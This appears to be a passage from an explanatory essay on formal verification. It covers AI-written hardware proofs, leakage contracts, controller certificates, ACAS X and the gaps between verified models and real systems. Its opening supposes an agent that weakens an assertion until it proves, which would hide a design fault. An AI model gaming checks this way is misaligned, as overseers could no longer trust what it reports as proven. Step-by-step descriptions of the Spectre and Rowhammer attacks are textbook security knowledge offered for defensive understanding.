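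Proving an assertion doesn't show that it is the right one. For the faulty bus circuit, the designer wants "a and b are never both on", which the tool would refute. An agent that keeps revising until the proof succeeds might add "unless both devices have just requested the bus". The tool would prove this version, and the fault would become part of the specification. Because Mashnoor's team scored any proved assertion as correct, the results don't show how often this would happen with faulty designs. The agent does check for vacuous proofs, which *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) lists among the common faults of AI-written assertions.

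### Proofs about arithmetic circuits

A model checker usually verifies one version of a circuit at a time, for example a 32-bit adder and then a 64-bit one. An agent that writes proofs in Lean can cover every width with one theorem. In *CircuitProver*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this for 63 small circuits written in the hardware language Chisel.

One of them is the carry-skip adder, which splits two long numbers into blocks of b bits. In ordinary addition, each block has to wait for the carry from the block before it. The carry-skip adder saves time by passing the carry straight through a block if, at every position, exactly one of the two numbers has a 1. This shortcut is correct because the two parts in such a block always add up to 2^b − 1, as 1010 and 0101 add up to 1111. With an incoming carry of 0, the sum fits in the block and the outgoing carry is 0. With an incoming carry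 of 1, the sum is 2^b, which leaves zeros in the block and an outgoing carry of 1. In both cases, the outgoing carry equals the incoming one. The agent proved this for one block and then extended the result to any number of blocks.

CircuitProver, running Claude Opus 4.8, proved all 63 circuits correct in an average of about eight minutes each. The same model without CircuitProver's library of reusable lemmas and advice proved 58. CircuitProver also verified the multipliers and dividers of two open-source processors, Rocket and XiangShan, in four to 50 minutes each.

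Lean checked these proofs, but they are about Lean translations of the circuits. Yang and colleagues tested the translations by running each circuit and its Lean version on every input at small widths. This test could miss a translation error that appears only at larger widths. The agent also wrote the formal specifications from English descriptions, and the team validated them the same way.

### Processors designed by agents

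Agents can now design whole processors, but the evidence that these designs are correct comes mainly from tests. In March 2026, Krishna and colleagues at the start-up Verkor reported that their system, Design Conductor, had designed a simple RISC-V processor in 12 hours from a 219-word document. The system produced everything from the RTL to a layout file. They estimate that the processor would be about as fast as a low-end Intel chip from 2011.

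The agent ran test programs on a simulation of its design and on Spike, a standard RISC-V simulator, and compared the results. The comparison showed that when the processor jumped, it completed the instruction after the jump, which it had already begun, instead of discarding it. The agent traced the fault and kept working until all its test programs passed. Verkor calls the design "verified", by which it means tested in simulation. It reported neither a proof of conformance nor a manufactured chip, and the layout uses an academic research design kit that doesn't correspond to any factory's process.

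*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes larger designs built by an updated version of the agent. The largest, a language-model accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units, took 80 hours. Verkor simulated it and laid it out for an FPGA. The agent also built a unit that adds and subtracts 32-bit floating-point numbers, and checked it with 918,000 test cases, about one for every 20 trillion possible pairs of operands. That many random tests would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a fault as rare as the Pentium's.

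Under human supervision, Itoh and Kadomoto's agents built a more complex RISC-V processor, which can start instructions out of order. Running the design on an FPGA exposed a problem that a short simulation had missed. One change made the processor faster in a test that repeated a program ten times. In a longer run, it became about 10 per cent slower from the 238th repetition on, because a component that predicts delays had got stuck in a bad state. This fault affected only speed, but a short test could also miss a fault that produces wrong results.

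In the auto-arch-tournament project, an agent proposed changes to a RISC-V processor, and each change had to pass formal verification. AI Beat's blog post *When the Agent Designs the Chip* reports that the agent proposed 73 changes and kept ten, which together raised the processor's benchmark score by 92 per cent. Itoh and Kadomoto describe the verification step only as "functional checks", so the result is weak evidence that anyone has proved the whole processor correct.

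### Hardware compared with software

AI-made proofs have gone further in software than in hardware. For Signal, agents proved security properties of a compiled program that uses a widely deployed library. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. The hardware proofs cover assertions about synthetic designs, small circuits and a few arithmetic units.

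One reason for the gap in proofs is a lack of material. Kang and colleagues found few verified RTL designs in public collections, and most commercial processor designs are secret. Another reason is that model checkers already automate much of the proof work, so agents can often help more by writing the properties to be checked.

Design Conductor's processor would be a natural next test because it is simple and handles instructions in order, which suits Reineke's definition of conformance. Ammann lists processor verification and instruction-set conformance as possible applications for ARIA's toolkit.

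### Spectre

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that works on processors that follow their instruction set exactly. Reineke explains it with a short program:

> If input < size of A: read y = A[input], then read B[y].

The check is meant to stop anyone from reading memory beyond the end of the list A. An attacker can get around it as follows:

1. The attacker supplies valid inputs until the processor predicts that the check will succeed.
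2. The attacker then supplies an input beyond the end of A. To save time, the processor starts the two reads before it has finished the check.
3. The first read fetches a secret from beyond the end of A, say 42. The second reads B[42] and leaves a copy in the cache, a small and fast memory.
4. The check fails. The processor discards both results, and its registers and main memory are as if the reads had never happened.
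5. The attacker times how long it takes to read each entry of B. B[42] takes a few cycles because it is in the cache, while the others can take hundreds.

The cache stores neighbouring entries together, so real attacks space the entries out.

An instruction set defines what happens to registers and main memory, but not how long an instruction takes or what is in the cache. A processor can therefore conform to its instruction set and still be vulnerable to Spectre. For the same reason, a program proved correct on a model of the instruction set can leak secrets.

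### Leakage contracts

Programmers need to know what a processor's timing can reveal, but manufacturers don't publish enough detail to work it out. A leakage contract provides this information by listing what an attacker may learn from each instruction.

Reineke's example is a processor that takes 32 cycles to divide, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A suitable contract is "every division reveals its divisor". The processor satisfies a contract if this holds:

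> Whenever two runs start with the same caches and other hidden state, and the contract reveals the same information in both, the attacker observes the same things in both.

A contract under which division reveals only the number being divided would fail. Dividing the same number takes one cycle when the divisor is 0 and 32 cycles when it is 42, so an attacker can distinguish two runs that should look identical under the contract. The first contract, under which division reveals the divisor, holds but is stricter than necessary. The timing reveals only whether the divisor is 0 or 1, yet a programmer relying on that contract would avoid dividing by any secret number.

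Contracts separate the work on hardware from the work on software. Hardware engineers prove that the processor satisfies the contract, and programmers prove, without having to model caches, that the information the contract allows their program to leak does not depend on secrets. Together, these proofs imply that the attacker learns nothing about the secrets.

Cryptographic programmers had long followed an informal contract of this kind. They assumed that secrets were safe if a program never used them to choose a branch or memory address, or as operands of instructions whose duration varies. Spectre showed that modern processors don't satisfy this contract, because they can also leak secrets through instructions whose results they later discard.

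*Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2023) presents the first proofs that RTL designs satisfy leakage contracts. The proofs cover three small RISC-V processors and rely on a tool that finds the necessary invariants automatically. Other researchers have since verified a simple out-of-order processor. Reineke says the methods do not yet scale to complex commercial processors, which outsiders couldn't examine because the designs are secret.

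For commercial chips, researchers therefore rely on tests. They run a program twice with inputs that the contract treats as indistinguishable and look for a difference that an attacker could observe. The tool Revizor found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors this way. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies similar tests to open designs before manufacture. Arm and Intel now guarantee that the timing of certain instructions does not depend on the data they process. This is close to a contract, but it doesn't rule out timing differences caused by instructions that the processor runs because of a wrong prediction.

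### Faults outside the design

A proof about a chip design does not rule out defects in the physical chips made from it. A speck of dust can break a wire in one chip and leave the next intact, so manufacturers test every chip. These tests can miss defects, and some defects develop only as a chip ages.

Most proofs about digital designs also treat every signal as 0 or 1, but a real wire carries a voltage that takes time to change. If a signal arrives too late, a register may store the wrong value. Engineers use software to estimate these delays. In Itoh and Kadomoto's final design, the slowest signal arrived an estimated 3 picoseconds before its deadline, in a clock cycle of about 7,700 picoseconds. Heat, a drop in voltage or ageing can slow signals, so designers add safety margins to such estimates. In memory chips, repeated access to one row of cells can also flip bits in a neighbouring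 row.

Someone in the supply chain could also tamper with a chip, for example by adding a circuit to the layout after the last equivalence check. This is harder to detect than tampering with software. Sutherland could compare his copy of Lean's library with the official one byte by byte. To compare a chip with its layout, an inspector usually has to strip away its layers and photograph each one. This destroys the chip, so a perfect match would be evidence only about other chips from the same batch.

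## Control software for physical systems

Whether a program brakes a car in time depends on both the program and the car, so a proof about such a program also needs a model of the physical process. That model usually consists of differential equations, which describe how fast quantities such as position and speed change at each moment.

The program acts in separate steps, while the car moves continuously. A hybrid model combines the two:

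> Repeat any number of times: run the controller once, then let the physical process continue until the controller runs again.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes differential dynamic logic, a formal language for claims about such models. Its basic formula, [α]P, means that every state the hybrid model α can reach satisfies P. People write proofs in this logic with the proof assistant KeYmaera X. Researchers used its predecessor to prove properties of lane controllers for highway traffic, an elevator controller and surgical robots, according to *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012). *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the logic to part of Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles.

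As with a program loop, the proof depends on an invariant. Here, both the controller's steps and the physical motion between them must preserve it.

### Braking for an obstacle

Suppose a car drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. If its brakes slow it by b metres per second every second, it stops after v²/(2b) metres. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and b = 5 m/s², that is 40 m. The invariant is that the car still has room to stop:

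> d ≥ v²/(2b)

Braking preserves this condition, because each metre the car travels shortens both the distance to the obstacle and the remaining braking distance by one metre. The braking distance is never negative, so d cannot become negative either, and the car never drives into the obstacle.

The controller checks the distance only every ε = 0.1 seconds. Between checks, the car may accelerate at up to A = 2 m/s². Before the controller allows this, it must make sure that the invariant will still hold at the next check. In 0.1 seconds of full acceleration, the car travels 2.01 m and its speed rises to 20.2 m/s, from which it needs 40.8 m to stop. The controller may therefore allow acceleration only if the obstacle is at least 42.8 m away. In general, the condition is:

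> d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

If the condition fails, the controller brakes. The last term is the extra 2.8 m, and a programmer could easily leave it out and compare d only with the braking distance. With the obstacle exactly 40 m away, that controller could accelerate once more and then be unable to stop in time. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) reports that proofs about several versions of a self-driving feature exposed similar dangerous edge cases caused by subtle changes in the decision logic.

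The proof holds for all positive values of A, b and ε, so one theorem covers many cars. But someone has to supply the value of b, and the theorem applies only if the brakes can achieve it. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², stopping takes 50 m. A car whose controller assumes 5 m/s² and starts to brake 40 m from the obstacle will hit it at about 9 m/s, or 32 km/h.

An engineer could set b to 4 m/s² instead. At 20 m/s, the controller would then need about 53 m before it could accelerate, even on a dry road, and would still be unsafe on ice. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes a model of adaptive cruise control with separate constants for the weakest and the strongest braking. This matters when one car follows another, because the car behind may brake weakly while the car in front brakes hard. If both travel at 20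 m/s, the car behind needs 40 m to stop when braking at 5 m/s², and the car in front needs 25 m at 8 m/s². The car behind must therefore keep a gap of at least 15 m, plus a margin for its reaction time.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

The equations for braking have a simple solution, but the equations for most nonlinear systems don't. Engineers can still prove properties of such a system with a function that assigns a number to each state. They only need to know how this number changes at each state, which they can calculate without solving the equations.

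A Lyapunov function establishes stability, for example that a drone returns to level flight after a gust. It works like the energy of a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. If x is the state and f(x) is its rate of change, a Lyapunov function V must meet these conditions:

- V is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else.
- V falls at every state except the resting state, which means that ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0.

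If a room's temperature differs from its target by x degrees, and the difference shrinks at x degrees per hour, then V = x² works because it changes at a rate of −2x².

A barrier certificate establishes safety. It is a function B with these properties:

- B ≥ 0 at every starting state.
- B < 0 at every unsafe state.
- B rises at every state where it is zero.

To reach an unsafe state, the system would have to take B from zero to a negative value, which the third condition makes impossible. In the braking example, the spare distance d − v²/(2b) plays a similar role. It stays constant while the car brakes, which is enough because this holds throughout the braking, not only where the spare distance is zero.

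*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a control problem that an AI agent solved. The system has two variables, x₁ and x₂, starts within 0.6 of the origin, and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The agent proposed a control rule and the function B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin and positive inside it. All starting states are inside this circle, and the whole disc is outside it. The agent then had to prove that the system always moves inwards when it is on the circle, which means that B must rise there. The control rule raises B at a rate of at least 1, a second effect never lowers it, and a third lowers it at a rate of at most 0.7, so B rises at a rate of at least 0.3. An automatic solver failed to prove this within 30 seconds because the equations contain a cosine, but the agent proved it in Lean on its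 third attempt.

### Random disturbances

With random gusts or sensor noise, engineers often can't prove that a system never becomes unsafe, but they can limit the probability. For this they use a function B for which high values mean danger:

> B ≥ 0 everywhere, B ≥ 1 on the unsafe set, and from any other state the average value of B after the next step is no higher than its current value.

A function that does not rise on average is a supermartingale, and it yields this bound:

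> P(the system ever reaches the unsafe set) ≤ B(starting state)

To see why, imagine many runs from the same state, each of which stops if it reaches the unsafe set. The average of B at the end cannot exceed its value at the start. B is at least 1 at the end of each run that reaches the unsafe set and at least 0 at the end of every other run, so the share of unsafe runs cannot exceed B at the start. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) states this theorem for programs with random behaviour.

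For example, a robot moves along a corridor with positions 0 to 10. It stops for good at its charging station at position 0, and there are stairs at position 10. At each step, it moves one position left or right with equal probability. The function B = k/10, where k is the robot's position, meets all the conditions, since the average of k − 1 and k + 1 is k. From position 2, the robot's chance of reaching the stairs is therefore at most 20 per cent, which is also the exact chance. If the robot were twice as likely to step towards the station, the true chance would be only about 0.3 per cent. The same function would be valid, but it would still give a bound of 20 per cent. Finding a function that gives a useful bound is much of the work.

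The bound applies to each starting state separately, so it can provide the guarantee Dalrymple asked for in 2024, as long as the model of the disturbances is right.

In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) tightened the bound for systems that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. They scale the function to be at most 1 at the start and at least λ in the unsafe region, which by the standard argument limits the chance of failure to 1/λ. But a system that moves only a short distance per step needs many steps to become unsafe, and their function shrinks on average at each step. Accounting for this lowers the limit for λ = 100 from 1 per cent to about 0.13 per cent in their example.

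### Certificates from neural networks

No general method constructs a Lyapunov function for every nonlinear system. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to serve as the function. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) do this in a loop:

1. They train a network to meet the Lyapunov conditions at a random sample of states.
2. A solver searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
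3. If the solver finds one, they add it and some nearby states to the sample and train the network again.
4. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the network is a valid Lyapunov function.

The solver checks the result, so nobody has to trust the training. For one system with two variables, the loop produced a valid function on the third attempt, over a circle of radius 100. The network had only two hidden neurons, and a run of this size took about four seconds. Across four systems with two or three variables, the loop took between 0.3 and 33 seconds, and in the slowest case the solver took nearly all of that time. Runs with bigger networks often timed out, and the loop is not guaranteed to finish.

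The number of variables is the main obstacle. Dividing the range of each variable into 100 parts gives 10,000 cells for two variables but a trillion for six. Solvers avoid checking every cell, but they still slow down sharply as variables are added. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) reports faster checks with many variables for one common type of network.

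Many tools also relax the conditions to make the problem easier, for example by ignoring a small area around the resting state. Cao and colleagues tested five earlier methods, most of them based on neural networks, on 51 systems. The methods certified 19 of the systems by their own criteria. When the researchers rechecked these certificates against the exact conditions, 11 passed, four failed, and the check was inconclusive for the other four.

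The guarantee also depends on the solver being correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that verifying a mature neural-network verifier would be nearly infeasible. The verifier can instead produce a proof that a small program checks, as in Necula's scheme for untrusted code. Researchers had built a certified checker of this kind, but the newer tools that give probabilistic guarantees still lacked one.

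### Combining certificates

One way to handle a large problem is to divide it into stages. Žikelić and colleagues had a neural network steer a point through nine rooms, with random noise at every step. A network trained on the whole route sometimes steered the point into a wall, and they could not prove any guarantee for it. They then trained separate networks for shorter stages and allowed up to four hours to find a certificate for each.

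Each stage ends in the region where the next one starts, and the next stage's certificate holds from every state in that region, so the guaranteed success rate for a whole route is the product of the rates for its stages. The final route has three stages with guaranteed rates of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent, which gives about 33 per cent overall. None of the plotted runs hit a wall, so the true rate may be much higher, but a 33 per cent guarantee is of little use. Even if each stage had a 99 per cent guarantee, a ten-stage route would have a guarantee of only about 90 per cent.

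Parts that operate at the same time need a different approach, because each part disturbs the others. Suppose each car in a line of self-driving cars changes its speed by at most 80 per cent as much as the car in front. After ten cars, a sudden change shrinks to at most 11 per cent of its original size. If the limit were 110 per cent, the change could grow to 2.6 times its original size. The certificate for each car must therefore include a limit on how much of a disturbance the car passes on.

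If the cars are alike, one certificate can cover all of them. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) proves that, if a network's structure meets certain conditions, certificates for a small system also yield certificates for a larger one without new verification. A power grid with many different generators would probably benefit less. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) also learns certificates for parts of large networks, but it tests them on samples alone and states that they are only candidates.

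### A main controller with a verified backup

Engineers can often avoid verifying a complex controller by limiting when it is in charge. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, the Simplex architecture, which has three parts:

- The main controller performs well but is unverified, and may be a neural network.
- The backup controller is simple and verified.
- A runtime monitor hands control to the backup when the system gets close to an unsafe state.

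*GURU* (2026) traces the design to a 2001 paper by Sha and reports that engineers have since applied it to flight control and spacecraft. The backup does not need to do everything the main controller can. A second copy of the main controller would be a poor backup because the same software fault could affect both.

In the braking example, the monitor would check every 0.1 seconds whether the obstacle is far enough away. If it is, the main controller may do anything within the assumed acceleration limit. If not, the backup controller applies the brakes. The safety proof doesn't refer to how the main controller makes decisions, so an AI agent could rewrite that controller every day without invalidating the proof. The proof still depends on the distance sensor, the switch and the assumed strength of the brakes.

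The better the backup, the more freedom the main controller has. The monitor takes over at 42.8 m with brakes certified for 5 m/s², but at 53 m with brakes certified for only 4 m/s². *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot with several verified backups, each able to recover from a different set of states. The monitor picks a suitable backup as conditions change, so the main controller can operate in more situations. In tests, the robot stayed safe under injected faults and with a main controller that had learned by imitation.

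A safety filter is an alternative to switching. It continuously adjusts the main controller's command so that a barrier condition still holds. The filter must solve an optimisation problem while the system is running, and Jäger and colleagues note that it can make the commands alternate rapidly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes putting such barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

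### ACAS X

An aircraft in flight can't reach safety by stopping, as a car usually can. When two aircraft are on a collision course, a pilot has little time to choose a manoeuvre. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises the pilot to climb or descend. It succeeds TCAS, which gives the same kind of advice.

Researchers built a hybrid model of such an encounter in which the system repeatedly chooses an advisory, the pilot follows it and both aircraft fly on. According to *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), the safety theorem has this form, in words:

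> If the first advisory is safe and certain initial conditions hold, and every new advisory is also safe, the aircraft never collide.

An advisory counts as safe if following it keeps the aircraft far enough apart without any further advisory. The researchers wrote this condition as a formula about the positions of both aircraft at every future time. This formula is easy to understand and suits the proof, but it would take too long to evaluate on board an aircraft. They therefore also wrote an equivalent formula for practical use. The theorem does not establish that ACAS X always chooses safe advisories, so someone has to compare its actual choices with the formula.

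The theorem also assumes a limit on the pilot's reaction time. Suppose another aircraft in level flight will cross the pilot's path in 25 seconds. A pilot who reacts after 5 seconds and climbs at 1,500 feet per minute gains 500 feet by then, ignoring the time it takes to reach that rate. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to react, the gain is only 375 feet.

Early proofs also assumed that the other aircraft keeps a constant velocity. But if both pilots start to climb at the same time and rate, the manoeuvre creates no separation. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) therefore models the encounter as a hybrid game, in which two players make separate choices. The proof must show that one player can ensure safety whatever the other does within the rules.

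### Proofs and certificates by AI agents

An expert usually has to write the proofs for hybrid games. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that combines GPT-5 with KeYmaera X on five difficult cases, including a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction and the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. The system proved all five, none of which KeYmaera X could prove automatically by itself, for about $6 to $16 each. One had taken a human expert three days, though this is an anecdote and not a controlled comparison.

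After each failed attempt, GPT-5 summarised what it had learned and what to try next. With the full list of earlier attempts instead of these summaries, it proved only two of the five.

In one case, a forest department must keep predator and prey populations above minimum levels. It can add animals but not remove them, and it does not know when it will next be able to add more. GPT-5's proof relies on a balance point at which births and deaths in each population cancel out. If both populations are at or below this point, the department can add exactly enough animals to reach it, and the numbers then stay constant for as long as necessary. The proof is valid but requires exact numbers. If the department added slightly too few animals, the model's populations would rise and fall around the balance point, and the proof would not apply.

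The researchers also asked the system to work out the control rules and the conditions under which they are safe. It succeeded in four of the five cases, with a limit of $10 per case.

Cao and colleagues tested their agent on a larger set of 105 systems. The agent proposes a certificate, and solvers or Lean check each condition exactly. If a condition fails, the agent receives a counterexample and can propose another certificate, up to five in total. It certified 81 systems in about two and a half hours. With solvers alone it certified 57, and with Lean alone 60. Using both helped because solvers are much faster on polynomials, while Lean can handle functions such as the cosine.

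The agent certified 66 of the 80 systems from earlier papers, but only 15 of the 25 that the researchers added. Most of the added systems have at least five variables, whereas only seven of the older ones do. In the 81 successful cases, solvers checked about 85 per cent of the conditions without producing a proof for Lean's kernel, so a user has to trust those solvers as well as the kernel.

All these results are about mathematical models. Neither team ran its controllers on a physical machine, so the evidence is weaker than for Signal, where agents verified a compiled program that people can run.

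ARIA originally hoped to produce verified controllers for real industries. Its *Safeguarded AI TA3 call for proposal* (2024) offered £5.4 million for a first phase and planned £8.4 million for a second. In the first phase, ARIA asked teams to find out what customers needed, collect data and design tests for future controllers. Possible applications included aircraft, energy systems and robots. ARIA's description of the programme mentions no finished controller from these teams.

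Its theory projects are closer to the methods in this section. ARIA funds Alessandro Abate at Oxford to work on certifying AI agents, and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham to extend supermartingale certificates to more complex specifications. Both helped develop the 2020 neural Lyapunov method, and Abate also worked on LLM2Cert.

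## Where the verified model and the real system differ

The case for verified artifacts depends on models that match real systems so closely that the remaining differences rarely matter. A model and a real system can differ in five places:

- **Code around the verified part**, such as the code that reads files and network messages.
- **The compiler and runtime**, which turn the verified code into instructions and support it while it runs.
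- **The operating system and devices**, which may return errors or partial results that the model excludes.
- **The physical machine**, whose memory and wires do not always keep or carry the right values.
- **Users and surroundings**, including attackers.

If attackers are among the users, a rare difference can still matter, because they can look for it and trigger it on purpose.

### Code around the verified part

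A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives when one crashes. The servers follow a protocol to agree on changes, and these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The search took more than eight months, and none of the bugs were in the proved protocols.

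| Where the bugs were | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Nine made servers crash or hang, and several gave clients wrong results |
| Specifications | 2 | A faulty program could have passed verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two could report success for a faulty program, and one stopped the prover from starting |

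One of the 11 let a client insert extra commands. Verdi's server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but it did not mark those inside a client's data. A client could ask for an item whose name contained a line break and a second command, and the server would run both. Its replies then fell out of step with the requests, so a request for one item returned the value of another. The proved protocol correctly kept the servers in agreement on the order of the commands it received, but the server should have treated the second command as part of the item's name.

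The worst tool bug was in a program that ran IronFleet's verifier and read its output. If the underlying prover crashed, the verifier printed two messages. The program read only the first and reported that the code had passed, even if the code asserted something false. A packaging mistake had made the prover crash, so this could easily have happened in practice. As with most of the Lean exploits, the fault was outside the part that does the logical reasoning.

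To demonstrate one specification bug, Fonseca's team changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer ignored repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification, although a request to add 1 to a counter would now add 2 if the network delivered it twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew their specification allowed this and did not consider it a bug.

The code that caused these problems was typically only a few hundred lines long. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had none of the 11 connection bugs. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. But they give a plausible reason for the difference in protocol bugs, which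 is that a proved component can violate its intended properties only if the code has a bug and the specification or verifier has another that hides it.

The study did not look for bugs in operating systems, hardware or the core of the verifiers, so it can't show how often those cause failures.

### The compiler and the runtime

Yang, Chen and colleagues tested 11 C compilers on randomly generated programs in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, writes programs that have only one correct output, so if a program gives different results when compiled by different compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without a warning.

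Six of the bugs that made CompCert, the verified compiler, produce wrong code were in its front end, which processes the C source before the proved passes begin. In one test, a function checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a truth value, which in C is 0 or 1. The result should always be true, but the code CompCert generated returned false. It apparently compared the numbers as unsigned integers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295.

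Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction that reserves memory has 16 bits for the amount, which limits it to 32,768 bytes. CompCert produced an instruction that reserved 44,432 bytes. The model set no limit, so the proof was valid, but the real processor has no such instruction. In this case the assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected it.

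Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code bugs in its proved optimisation passes, although they found some in the corresponding part of every other compiler. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover the number conversions that had gone wrong, and by early 2011 Csmith could no longer make the development version produce wrong code. Csmith's test programs included no floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions. Tom's Hardware calls CompCert "in practical terms, bulletproof", which is a fair description of the proved passes but not of the whole compiler that Yang's team first tested, which sometimes produced wrong code.

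A correct function can also fail because the machine runs out of resources. In Coq, a function may call itself any number of times, but in the ordinary program that Verdi's developers produced from their proved code, each such call used part of the stack, a limited area of memory. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran a proved function to list the missing entries, exhausted its stack and crashed. The recovering server could then crash the next one in the same way.

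A recent example is lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is:

> For all data smaller than 1 gigabyte: decompress(compress(data)) = data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes a weekend-long attack on the library by a Claude agent. The agent received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it would not know the code had been verified. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried some 105 million inputs. It found no memory faults in the proved code, but two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover.

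The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, with the extra space for bookkeeping. These are 64-bit numbers, so if n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this by claiming to contain 2^64 − 1 bytes of compressed data. Like the absolute-value function, the code would be correct if machine integers had no size limit. When the post appeared, the bug affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

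The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archives, for which nobody had proved anything. The code tried to reserve as much memory as the size stated in a file, without checking it, so a file with an enormous stated size crashed the program. Ordinary unzip programs compare the stated size with the file's real size. The theorem above doesn't rule out this bug because it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can send anything.

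This is one tester's own account, but he published a five-line program that reproduces the runtime bug, so other people can check it easily.

### The operating system and devices

Many of the bugs that Fonseca's team found came from wrong assumptions about how operating systems and networks behave. When a program reads data from the network, Linux may return only part of a message. Verdi's server treated every read as a complete message, and crashed when it received only part of one.

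Disks caused similar trouble. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. A crash between these steps lost the data. If a restarting server could not open its snapshot because of a temporary error, such as too many open files, it assumed that no snapshot existed and answered clients as if the earlier operations had never happened.

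Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages. If a user sets a value to "NA" and then to "Request", and the network later delivers the first message again, the server reapplies it and the value goes back to "NA". Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that their guarantee holds if communication behaves as the model describes, but communication over UDP does not.

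Differences of this kind are comparatively easy to remove. A model can let the operating system return any number of bytes, let a write stop halfway and let the network repeat any message. The proof must then show that the program works correctly in all these cases. This takes longer, but the necessary knowledge already exists.

### Rowhammer

Unlike Spectre, which leaks secrets from processors that follow their instruction set, Rowhammer makes a computer's memory behave in ways the instruction set doesn't allow. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks, so the memory restores every row of cells, typically every 64 milliseconds.

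The memory reads a row by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along the row. This slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes their cells lose charge faster. A single access does no harm, but a program that opens a row every 50 nanoseconds can do so about 1.3 million times before the next refresh. By then a neighbouring cell may have lost so much charge that a 1 reads as a 0, or the reverse. In 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel reported flipping bits this way in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

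An attacker can turn such a flip into control of the computer:

1. The operating system keeps tables in memory that determine which areas each program may use.
2. The attacker's program arranges for one of these tables to occupy a row next to memory that the program is allowed to read.
3. It reads its own memory over and over until a bit in the table flips.
4. If the altered entry now gives the program access to one of the tables, the program can rewrite that table and reach any memory it likes.

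In 2015, Google researchers demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on Linux, in which a program repeatedly accesses its own memory to flip bits in nearby memory cells. The program never executes a forbidden instruction. A proof that programs can't reach each other's memory would remain valid, but it wouldn't rule out this attack because it assumes that memory keeps the values stored in it. seL4's developers state this assumption openly.

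Engineers could write a more realistic model, in which memory keeps its contents only if no row is opened more than N times between refreshes. They would then have to prove that the memory controller enforces this limit. But N differs between chips and has fallen as manufacturers have made cells smaller, so someone has to measure it.

Manufacturers have added defences. Error-correcting memory typically repairs one wrong bit in a 64-bit word and detects two, but three flipped bits can go undetected. Other chips refresh the rows next to those that a program opens often, but researchers have found access patterns that evade this too.

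### The objection that the world is too complex to model

Engineers understand networks and memory chips well enough to improve their models of them. Andrew Dickson, a critic of Dalrymple and colleagues' Guaranteed Safe AI framework, argues that nobody can do the same for the AI risks that matter most. Ammann quotes and answers his main points in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

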